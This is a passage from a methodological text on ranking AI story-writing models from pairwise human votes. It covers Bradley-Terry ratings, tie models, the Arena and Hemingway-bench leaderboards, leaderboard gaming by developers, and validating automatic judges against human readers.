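Researchers often do better to name one main question in advance, usually overall preference, and judge the study by that. They can then report results for the other qualities, with their intervals, as possible findings to test in a later study.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who has seen the votes can find a reasonable argument for almost any counting rule. In the invented data, the treatment of ties alone gives A four different results, and dropping careless readers or merging pairs could produce more. Preregistration prevents this by publishing a dated plan before the votes are collected. Chakrabarty and colleagues registered their hypotheses, outcomes, design and analysis with the Open Science Framework, an online archive, and listed their later deviations from the plan. Other people can therefore check that the comparison between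 two panels was part of the original design.

Researchers planning a study of stories should state the main question and how they will count ties, merge votes and exclude readers. They should also give the number of prompts, readers and votes per pair, any equivalence margin, and the correction for multiple tests. The plan should include when the study will stop, because checking the results five times during the study and stopping at the first significant lead raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

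The plan also needs to specify how to calculate the interval. Both versions of the study of psychological depth give the same statistical formula, so a plan containing only that formula would have allowed either version's interval. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by writing the analysis program before the study starts, testing it on invented votes and registering the code with the plan. A small pilot can provide rough values of r and s for calculating the sample size, but researchers should leave its votes out of the final count if they used them to choose the question or the analysis.

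## Ranking several models from pair votes

A study of two models produces one win rate. Nine models form 36 pairs, each with its own win rate, and some pairs may have few votes or none. To rank all the models in one list, researchers usually give each model a strength score, choosing the scores that best fit all the votes together.

### From votes to strengths

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Zermelo had found it in 1929, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, point out. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

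chance that A beats B = a / (a + b)

If models A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions.

A program searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. With those strengths, the formula predicts the same total number of wins for each model, across all its opponents, as the model actually had. The search works only if a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. It also fails for a model that has won every vote, because a higher strength would always fit better.

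Leaderboards usually convert strengths into rating points on a scale borrowed from chess:

A's rating − B's rating = 400 × log₁₀(a / b)

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 50.6% |
| 35 points | 55% |
| 70 points | 60% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

As with Thurstone's scores, the zero point is arbitrary, so only gaps within one list have a meaning.

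The formula can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. The human readers in *STORYTELLER*, for example, never compared GPT-4o with LongWriter, but the new system had a win rate of 91% against GPT-4o and 79% against LongWriter. If there were no ties, those rates put the new system 402 points above GPT-4o and 230 above LongWriter. LongWriter would then be 172 points above GPT-4o and should beat it about 73% of the time. This prediction may be correct, but it depends on the formula's assumption that one number describes each model.

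### Three ways to treat a tie

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. The simplest remedy is the half-credit rule, which gives A 81 wins and B 69 in the invented data set. A's lead is then 400 × log₁₀(81/69), or 28 points.

Rao and Kupper proposed a threshold in 1967. On each vote, the reader perceives some difference between the stories and calls a tie if it is too small. A tie parameter ν, which is at least 1, sets the size of the threshold:

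chance of a win for A = a / (a + νb)

chance of a win for B = b / (b + νa)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The invented shares of 44% wins, 20% ties and 36% losses require a/b to be 1.18 and ν to be 1.50. A then leads by 29 points, and readers call a tie when they perceive a difference of less than 71 points in either direction.

Davidson's version, from 1970, makes wins for A, wins for B and ties occur in the ratio

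a : b : ν√(ab)

Wins and losses are then in the ratio a to b, regardless of the number of ties. For two models, this gives a lead of 400 × log₁₀(66/54), or 35 points, the same as dropping the ties. With more than two models, ties affect the ratings because a tie with a strong opponent suggests that a model is strong.

The difference between 28 and 35 points is small compared with the uncertainty. The previous section's interval grouped by pair, 45.1% to 62.9%, corresponds to a range from a 34-point deficit to a 92-point lead. The invented votes also can't show whether Rao and Kupper's formula or Davidson's describes readers better, since each has two adjustable numbers and fits the three shares exactly. Their predictions differ when the models' ratings are far apart. With the values of ν that fit the invented data, a model 400 points ahead would win 87% and tie 7% of its comparisons under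 Rao and Kupper's formula, but win 79% and tie 13% under Davidson's.

Ameli and colleagues tried both on public votes from Chatbot Arena, and neither did well. With one tie parameter for all models, the errors on ties were above 10%. They therefore gave each model its own tie parameter and added the two models' parameters for each pairing. This cut the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount. Chatbot Arena had collected over two million votes on more than 150 models in its first year, enough to estimate many extra parameters. In a study with four models and a few hundred votes, the extra parameters would mostly fit noise.

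The site is now called Arena, and two copies of its ranking for all text, stored on 18 November 2026, show how counting ties changes the scores. With ties counted, the leader, a Google model, had 1,526 points and Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had 1,277. Without ties, they had 1,550 and 1,194. Leaving out ties widened the gap from 249 points to 356, but the top eight models stayed in the same order. The larger gap implies that the leader wins 89% of decisive votes, and the smaller one implies that it gets 81% of the credit when a tie counts as half a win. Both can be right if the two models would tie about a fifth of the time.

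All these formulas treat a tie as evidence that two models are close in strength, but a tie may also come from the prompt. A strong and a weak model may both write a good two-line birthday rhyme, for example, so a tie on that prompt is weak evidence about either. We can't tell from the Arena figures how common this is. About 23% of the leader's votes were ties, compared with 34% of Llama 3 70B's, but Arena now collects some votes in a way that produces no ties, which lowers the rate for newer models. A study of stories could separate the two causes by having many models write to the same prompts. If one prompt produces ties whichever models are compared, the prompt is probably the cause.

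### Nine story writers in a research study

Huot and colleagues ranked nine sources of stories this way. Their system, Agents' Room, divides the work among several copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. Four planning agents decide on the conflict, characters, setting and plot, and write notes that the other agents can read. Five writing agents then each write one part of the story, from the opening to the resolution.

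The researchers tested planning agents alone, writing agents alone and both together, using prompted agents and then fine-tuned ones for each version. The 123 human stories in the training set lacked the plans needed for fine-tuning, so a larger model derived a plan from each finished story. The other three sources of stories were a prompted Gemini and a fine-tuned Gemini, which each wrote the whole story in one go, and human writers who had revised their work in workshops.

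Readers gave 9,900 answers, which matches 36 pairings times 55 prompts times five questions. Human stories ranked first on every question, with a smaller lead on language use. The best systems were the two fine-tuned versions with writing agents, one with planning and one without. All the versions with writing agents beat the models that wrote the story in one go. Planning alone did not do well, perhaps because a single simple agent had to turn the whole plan into a story.

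Each pairing in this design had only 55 votes on a given question, so the interval around a single win rate would be about 13 points either way. Pooling the votes helps because each system's strength is then estimated from its votes against all eight rivals, 440 in total. Those votes aren't independent, however, because each system wrote only one story per prompt, and one bad story could lose to all eight rivals. Intervals for the strengths should therefore be computed by resampling whole prompts, with all their stories and votes.

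Huot and colleagues checked whether readers preferred longer stories, because the systems with writing agents wrote stories more than twice as long as the other sources did. Readers chose the longer story in about 51% of decisive votes. A preference for length seems unlikely to explain the human stories' wins, since they beat much longer ones. The figure is less informative about the systems, because human wins over long stories lower it and could hide some preference for length in other comparisons. It also suggests that the writing agents won by a modest margin, since large wins for their long stories over the short ones should have raised the figure well above half.

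### Arena's public ranking

Arena runs continuously and adds new models every few days, whereas research papers compare a handful of systems once. On 22 November 2026, Arena's creative-writing ranking covered 425 models and about 1.5 million votes (Arena, 2026). Those votes appear to be for creative writing alone, since Arena's ranking for all text had 9.2 million votes on the same day. The table compares six models in the two rankings.

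| Model | Creative writing | All text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,525 (1st) | 1,502 (8th) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,521 (2nd) | 1,520 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,518 (3rd) | 1,507 (5th) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,518 (4th) | 1,527 (1st) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,504 (5th) | 1,512 (3rd) |
| Muse Wonder | 1,488 (12th) | 1,512 (4th) |

Fable 5.2 is 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon in creative writing and 25 points behind it overall. A general ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model writes the best stories, and even the creative-writing category covers more than fiction.

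The four-point lead at the top means that Fable 5.2 would be expected to score 50.6% against Gemini 4 Argon, counting each tie as half a win. Two days earlier, its lead on Arena was nine points, at 1,529 to 1,520. Fable 5.2 then lost four points and Argon gained one, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 1,498.

The November ranking shows no intervals, but a copy of the same category from 3 March 2026 does. Arena's leader then was an Anthropic model with a score of 1,487 ± 18 from 1,144 votes, and its possible ranks ran from first to eighth. A Google model three points behind had an interval of ±9 points from 5,602 votes, and a model with 13,181 votes had an interval of ±6. The intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes, as expected. At that rate, two models would each need about 50,000 votes in the category before a four-point gap between them could be distinguished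 from chance. The model with the most votes in March had 28,394.

The million and a half votes are spread over hundreds of models, and a new model can top the list with only about a thousand. The top is also where a new model is most likely to land if its early votes favored it by chance.

Even an exact four-point lead would hardly matter to someone choosing a model. Wainer (2022) suggests a more useful way to report such results in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*. He calculates the probability that one algorithm is better than another and applies an equivalence margin to the win probabilities. With a margin of 5 percentage points around 50%, two models are equivalent if their ratings are within 35 points of each other. The first ten models in Arena's creative-writing list were all within 35 points of the leader, so a reader could treat them as one group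 until intervals show otherwise.

### What Arena corrects for

The formula can include factors other than model strength. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a change that made this necessary. Since March, the site had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and on 12 May 2026 it began counting those votes. They shrink the intervals faster, but they come from people in the middle of a conversation, whose requests are longer, harder and more often about coding. Arena uses only the votes that pick a side, so this source adds no ties.

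Arena found two biases in the new votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. The site added a term for each bias to the formula, so that

log-odds that the left-hand model wins = its log-strength − the other's log-strength + left-hand bonus + same-company bonus

The same-company bonus applies only when one of the two models qualifies. If that is the right-hand model, the bonus counts against the left-hand one. The program estimates both bonuses along with the models' strengths. If votes between two equally strong models split 55 to 45 in favour of the left, the left-hand bonus is worth 35 points, far more than the gap at the top of the list. The correction works even when the models don't appear equally often on each side.

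The same-company effect could plausibly occur with fiction. A reader who is halfway through a story may prefer the continuation that sounds like the earlier chapters, even if the other is better written. That preference biases a ranking of writers, but it is reasonable if the reader wants the next chapter in the same voice.

### Hemingway-bench, a ranking by professional writers

Surge AI, a company that sells human-made data to AI developers, runs *Hemingway-bench*, a ranking based on the judgments of professional writers rather than quick public votes. The judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. By the time it launched, they had made over 5,000 blind comparisons, rating overall quality and eight aspects such as creativity, coherence and humour. The ranking covered 35 models in August 2026.

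| Place | Model | Rating | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,118 | 1,097–1,139 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,075 | 1,053–1,097 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,069 | 1,053–1,085 |
| 4 | Kimi K3 | 1,066 | 1,044–1,088 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,066 | 1,048–1,084 |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,061 | 1,040–1,082 |

First place is secure, although the top two intervals touch. If they are 95% intervals with roughly independent errors, the 43-point gap between the top two models is about 2.8 times its standard error. The order below first place is mostly uncertain. Gemini 3 Flash, in ninth place, is only 22 points behind second place, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

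One of the published examples shows how little can be inferred about a single story from a model's rating. The prompt asks for an understated story about a man who helps an elderly neighbour look for a cat she may not own. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's version, in which the man keeps joining the searches after he has stopped expecting to find a cat, and called Gemini 3 Flash's version generic. Gemini 3 Flash is 38 points ahead of Opus 4.5 in the ranking, but on the usual scale a model that far behind should still win about 45% of the time.

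The prompts include business documents and everyday messages, such as emails to a landlord, as well as the fiction that the name suggests. Surge AI describes one version of GPT-5.2 as excellent at emails and marketing copy but weak at creative tasks. A single score averages both kinds of writing, so someone choosing a model to write stories would need a separate ranking for the fiction prompts.

The two rankings can be roughly compared using the models that appear in both. The Arena ratings are from November, and Arena ran the three Claude models at high effort, while Surge AI used the default settings.

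| Model | Arena, creative writing | Hemingway-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,501 | 1,118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 | 1,046 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,489 | 1,038 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,484 | 1,054 |

Both lists put Fable 5 first among these four, but its lead over Opus 4.6 is 3 points on Arena and 72 on Hemingway-bench. If both use the 400-point scale, that is the difference between an even match and a 60% win rate, which is too large to be explained by chance in the Hemingway-bench votes alone. Gemini 3 Pro is behind Opus 4.6 on Arena and ahead of it on Hemingway-bench, but this is much weaker evidence that the lists differ, because the Hemingway-bench lead is only 8 points, well within the uncertainty.

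Surge AI blames such differences on Arena's voters, who it says often spend only seconds on a comparison and reward confident prose, polished formatting and punchy phrasing. Its article mentions stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair, an error that a hurried reader would miss. The explanation is plausible because Chakrabarty and colleagues found a gap between trained and general readers. But Surge AI sells expert judgement and gives no measurements of how long Arena's voters take. The prompts, task mix, settings and dates also differ, so the readers may explain only part of the disagreement.

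### Cycles

A ranking assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. Ameli and colleagues explain that, under the formula, readers who prefer A to B and B to C must prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C. Real votes can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

This can happen even if every reader is perfectly consistent. Suppose A writes the best plots, B the best prose and C the best jokes, and that readers fall into three equal groups:

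| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot readers | A | B | C |
| Prose readers | B | C | A |
| Humour readers | C | A | B |

Two out of three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If all three pairings have the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C equal strengths and predicts an even split in every pairing, which is wrong by 17 percentage points each time.

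The result is worse when some pairings have more votes than others. Suppose A and B meet 900 times and the other two pairings have 100 votes each. A's many wins over B now have the most influence on the fitted ratings, which put A 50 points above C and 100 above B, even though two thirds of readers still prefer C to A. An organiser could therefore change the order by choosing which models meet most often, even if readers' opinions stayed the same.

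Small samples also produce cycles by accident. If three models are equally good and chance decides a winner in each pairing, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. The nine sources in the study by Huot and colleagues form 84 groups of three, so a few cycles among closely matched systems would be little evidence of a real cycle. The useful check is to compare each pairing's actual win rate with the rate that the fitted strengths predict. When the two differ by much more than the pairing's interval allows, the report should give that pairing's win rates next to the ranking.

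### What one score hides about readers

Groups of readers can disagree without producing a cycle, and the ranking then doesn't show their disagreement. In the earlier example, which split the invented votes between one trained writer and two members of the public, model A led by 28 points overall but trailed by 56 points with the writer and led by 70 with the public.

Separate results for each group are again the simplest solution, but with nine models, a small panel of trained writers may cast too few votes to fit the formula for that group alone. Researchers can then fit all the votes together and let each model's strength differ between the groups only as far as the data support. Both methods require a record of who cast each vote, and public sites may have little information about their voters.

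### Tuning a model for votes

A high place on a public list is good advertising, so developers have a reason to train models to win votes. Such training is fair if people enjoy a model's stories more as a result, since the model has then improved in a way that matters to them. Problems arise when voters reward something they wouldn't want in a story they read carefully, or when the model on the list isn't the one people can use.

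In the best-known case, Meta had a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena in April 2025 under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025) reprinted Arena's statement, which described that version as customised to optimise for human preference. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that anyone could read the answers. It also added the publicly downloadable version and changed its rules to prevent similar confusion.

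In November 2026, the public version of Maverick ranked 237th in Arena's creative-writing list, below the original GPT-4o from May 2024 at 203rd. On Hemingway-bench it ranked 34th of 35. These rankings are for the model that writers could download, unlike the experimental version's rating. They don't measure how much the customising had helped, because neither list includes the experimental version.

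A maker can also gain points without training anything. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a model under code names and publishes only the best result. If each version has enough votes for an interval of 18 points either way, the published score will be about 14 points too high on average. On Arena's November list, an extra 14 points would bring the fifth-placed model, at 1,504, level with third place. The advantage disappears if the chosen version's score is based only on new votes.

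Anyone who runs a ranking of story-writing models can ask developers to enter the exact version that customers get, and publish how many versions each developer tried. It also helps to keep some prompts and readers out of the public votes. If a model rises sharply on the public list while its win rate with those readers stays the same, public voters are rewarding something that the other readers don't value.

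## Checking an automatic judge against human votes

Researchers use an automatic judge, either a ready-made language model or a trained scoring model, mainly so that people have to read fewer stories. Singh and colleagues had 960 pairs of stories to evaluate. One human vote on each pair would have cost $7,200 at $7.50 a pair, the rate trained readers earned in the experiment with two panels. Instead, language models scored every story, and people scored 50 pairs and directly compared another 30.

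Researchers usually check an automatic judge by reporting how often it chose the same story as the human readers, but that percentage depends heavily on how the researchers handle ties and split votes. A judge can match readers on most pairs and still get the win rate badly wrong.

### One judge with six scores

Suppose an automatic judge reads the 50 invented pairs and has to choose a story each time.

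| Readers' votes | Pairs | Judge chose A | Judge chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| AAT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| AAB | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| ATB, TTT, ATT or BTT | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ABB | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| BBT | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| BBB | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 34 | 16 |

The judge chose the same story as the majority of readers in 29 pairs. That one result can produce several scores.

| What the score includes | Judge's score | Best possible score without calling ties |
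|---|---|---|
| All 50 pairs, with three-way splits as ties | 58% | 78% |
| The 44 pairs with a majority label | 66% | 89% |
| The 39 pairs in which a majority preferred one story | 74% | 100% |
| The 26 of those in which nobody preferred the other story | 85% | 100% |
| The 13 unanimous pairs with a winner | 92% | 100% |
| All 120 decisive votes, counted singly | 70% | 84% |

The first row uses the rule from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), under which a human tie counts as matched only if the judge also calls a tie. In the next four rows, the score rises to 92% because the close pairs are left out.

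The last row shows that disagreement between readers limits how many votes any judge can match. When two readers prefer A's story and one prefers B's, no choice can match all three, and even the best set of choices matches only 101 of the 120 decisive votes. Scoring against majority labels hides this limit, but another panel might have produced different labels. If 60% of the public preferred the same story in a pair, a judge that always chose it would match the majority of three random readers only 65% of the time. It is more useful to compare the judge with another reader. In the invented data, two readers agreed 67% of the time when both chose a story, so the judge, at 70%, matches readers about as often as another reader does.

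Yet this judge gives A a win rate of 68%, while the readers' half-credit rate is 54%. Much of the gap comes from the 11 pairs in which neither story had a majority, because the judge chose A's story in nine of them. In the other 39 pairs, the judge chose A in 64% and the readers' majority chose A in 59%. Dropping close pairs therefore hides most of the judge's bias as well as raising its score.

### Reddit upvotes as the right answer

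LitBench, the test by Fein and colleagues, contains 2,480 pairs of stories that people posted on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts from 2023 onwards. The "correct" story in each pair is the one with more upvotes, so readers didn't vote on the pairs themselves. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. They also required the more popular story to be the later one, so that it couldn't win just by having been online longer.

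The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 agreed on 70%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, agreed on 58%. The researchers then trained two kinds of judge on 43,827 pairs of older stories from the same forum. The first gives each story a score, which works like a log-strength in the Bradley-Terry model, and training adjusts the scores to make the upvoted stories more likely to win. The second names the better story. Both agreed with the upvotes on 78% of pairs, but agreement fell to 72% when the second kind wrote out its reasoning first.

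These scores measure how well a judge predicts popularity on one forum. Voters there don't compare two stories side by side, and may upvote one without having read the other. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and noticed that winners often had a twist or a clever joke. The trained judges had thousands of examples of this taste to learn from, which may explain part of their five-point lead. The paper gives no score for human readers on the same pairs, so we can't tell how close 78% is to the highest achievable score.

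A separate human study tested one of the trained judges on stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and the worst. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers, from a total of 46 in the United States and Britain, then compared the two. They chose the story the judge had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. The paper doesn't explain the remaining 2%. As a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

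Fein and colleagues present this as validation of their judges, but it is only weak evidence that the trained judge detects something people like. The best and worst of 64 stories should be much easier to tell apart than two typical ones, yet the story the judge ranked lowest still got two fifths of the votes. The drop from 78% to 57% doesn't cleanly measure how much worse the judge does on AI stories, because an upvote total combines many people's opinions, while the 57% comes from single choices. Still, Claude's good score on human stories did not guarantee that it could judge stories by models.

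### WritingPreferenceBench

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called WritingPreferenceBench from texts by 20 language models. It has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres from fiction and poetry to product manuals. The researchers removed texts with serious language errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, so that the remaining differences would be in creativity, style and feeling.

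Annotators with eight hours of training scored each text from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. In the English pairs, the winners averaged 2.9 and the losers 1.6. Removing the close pairs should have made the test fairly easy, but most automatic judges did badly.

| Kind of judge | Models tested | Headline accuracy | Average over all models and both languages |
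|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scoring models that output only a number | 4 | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Ready-made language models | 14 | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Trained judges that write out reasoning first | 3 | 81.8% | about 65% |

The headline figures are not comparable, because 81.8% is the English score of the best of three reasoning judges, while the other two figures are averages. The remaining reasoning judges scored 57% and 63% in English, so written reasoning alone can't explain the high score. The first group also probably contains a copying error, since two models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres.

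Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the English winners averaged 1,450 words and the losers 840. A judge that simply favoured longer texts could therefore have scored higher. For fiction alone, the ready-made judges averaged about 53% agreement with human votes in English and 66% in Chinese.

Chen and colleagues tested newer judges on 263 of these pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 79% of pairs when the order changed, while Kimi-K2.6 did so on only 11%. Kimi-K2.6 was still right only 56% of the time, so a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders can still often be wrong.

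Their results also show how dropping difficult pairs can flatter a real judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an accuracy of 58.4% but contradicted itself on 62% of pairs. If it always chose one of the texts, each contradiction gave one right answer and one wrong one, or 50%. Its accuracy on the other 38% of pairs must then have been

(58.4 − 0.62 × 50) / 0.38 = 72%

Leaving out the contradictory verdicts could have raised this judge's reported figure from 58% to 72%. These tests didn't use any of the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, and those models may well do better.

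### Following instructions and writing well

An automatic judge may agree with readers more on some questions than on others. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues compared an automatic judge with human readers on 30 pairs of stories, with one reader per pair. The judge and the reader chose the same story, or both called a tie, on 63.3% of pairs when assessing how well the stories followed the prompt's constraints, and on 40.0% when assessing the quality of the creative writing. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.544 for constraints and 0.078 for quality.

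This makes sense, since a judge can more easily check whether a story contains a required phrase than whether it is good. But the percentages represent 19 and 12 pairs, with 95% intervals of about 46% to 78% and 25% to 58%. Each pair also had only one reader, so the study can't show whether the judge was wrong about quality or whether a second reader would have disagreed with the first just as often.

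When the order of the stories was reversed, the judge gave the same verdict in 25 of the 30 pairs for quality and 23 for constraints. It was therefore slightly more consistent on quality, even though it agreed less with the human votes there.

### Fifty-nine pairs out of sixty

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the study with seven student readers, also used an automatic judge. The judge scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the story with the higher average won. The reasoning model's story won in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), while the readers gave that model 55.2% of their votes.

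Those two figures alone don't prove that the judge was biased. If 55% of readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always predicted the majority would have chosen that model all 60 times. The DeepSeek results are better evidence of bias. Readers gave DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, 42.9% of the votes against DeepSeek-V3, but the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs and matched the readers' majority in only six. In one of those pairs, all seven readers preferred V3's story and the judge chose R1's. The size of the bias is uncertain because the comparison had only 20 pairs and seven readers.

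Comparing votes pair by pair would not have revealed the problem. The judge nearly always chose the reasoning model, so it must have matched between 53% and 57% of the readers' votes. Two readers matched each other only 51.9% of the time, so by that measure the judge looked slightly better than a human reader.

Beforehand, the researchers had taken examples for the judge's prompts from a fifth of 97 older, human-rated stories and tested the judge on the rest. Its scores correlated at 0.644 with the average human ratings. Those stories differed widely in quality, so a judge could do well by separating good ones from bad ones. The agreement with human ratings did not carry over to the new pairs because the stories in each pair were much closer in quality, which left more room for the judge's stylistic preferences to decide the result.

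A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a story's quality, as readers see it, and an unrelated preference for some style, and that the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.64 with the readers'. If the spread in quality shrinks to a quarter of its original size and the spread in style stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.20, although the judge has not changed.

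None of the older stories were written by the new reasoning models either, so testing on them couldn't show whether the judge prefers those models' style. The researchers also used the same validation stories to choose the best set-up for each quality, so 0.644 is somewhat optimistic, as they acknowledge.

Sentence length may be part of the explanation. Across the 120 new stories, those with shorter sentences tended to get higher engagement scores (a correlation of −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost the same length, so something else must have affected the judge's scores for those two models.

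The judge combined five set-ups, and all of them favoured the reasoning models, in 87% to 99% of the comparisons where they gave the stories different scores. Four of the five used closely related models (three used Llama 3.1 70B and one used Llama 3.3 70B), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges would be. Averaging reduces errors that differ between set-ups but not a bias they share, which only a comparison with the human votes could reveal.

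### A preference for AI writing

Comparisons of human and AI stories carry an extra risk. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human stories from Reddit and 100 stories by five recent models. They had 115 people and one automatic judge, Llama 3.3 70B, score stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The table gives the average scores for four of these qualities.

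| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge's scores favoured the AI stories by more than the readers' did on nine of the 11 qualities. On overall creativity, the gap between AI and human stories was about the same for the judge and the readers. This was one of six qualities on which the judge gave every AI story a perfect 5. If researchers turned those scores into wins and losses, a human story could tie with an AI story on these six qualities but never beat one. The judge was a Llama model and none of the five models that wrote the stories was, so the result isn't simply due to the judge's scores favouring its own writing.

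The study has some weaknesses as a test of bias. The human and AI stories answered different prompts, and each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Some readers may therefore have judged human plots in an AI's prose, which would make the two groups of stories seem more alike.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias with a different method, in which judges picked the preferred story out of four. Existing scoring models did worse when a person had written the preferred story and models had written the others. Overall, the best ready-made judge was right 66.3% of the time, and one that the researchers trained on stories was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But for many items, four language models had voted on the answer before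 people checked it, so the overall scores partly measure agreement with other language models.

### Running a human check

A judge's score on LitBench or any other public test can help researchers decide which judge to try first. To find out whether that judge works for a particular study, they need human votes on stories from that study.

1. Fix the judge's instructions and settings, using other pairs to develop them. Run the judge on every pair in both orders.
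2. Draw the pairs for the human check at random, with enough from each combination of models. Keep the close ones. With 200 pairs, the margin of error for the judge's agreement with the majority is about 7 points either way.
3. Collect at least three votes per pair from the kind of reader the study is about. Offer a tie, and don't show readers the judge's verdicts.
4. Report how often the judge matches a single reader, next to how often two readers match each other.
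5. Compare the judge's win rate with the readers' separately for each combination of models. Decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable.
6. If the gap is too large, base the result on the human votes and use the judge only to make it more precise.

For the last step, researchers can use

adjusted win rate = H + w × (J₂ − J₁)

where H is the readers' win rate on the checked pairs, J₁ is the judge's rate on the same pairs and J₂ is its rate on a larger set. The weight w is the covariance between the judge's and the readers' scores across the checked pairs, divided by the variance of the judge's scores.

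In the invented data, H is 54%, J₁ is 68% and w is 0.33. If the judge chose A in 64% of 1,000 further pairs, A's adjusted win rate would be 54 + 0.33 × (64 − 68), or about 52.7%. The standard error would be about 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the human votes alone. Applying the judge's full difference (w = 1) would raise the standard error to about 6.1 points, which is worse than using only the human votes. Even with the best weight, the 1,000 automatic verdicts add only as much precision as human votes on about 15 more pairs.
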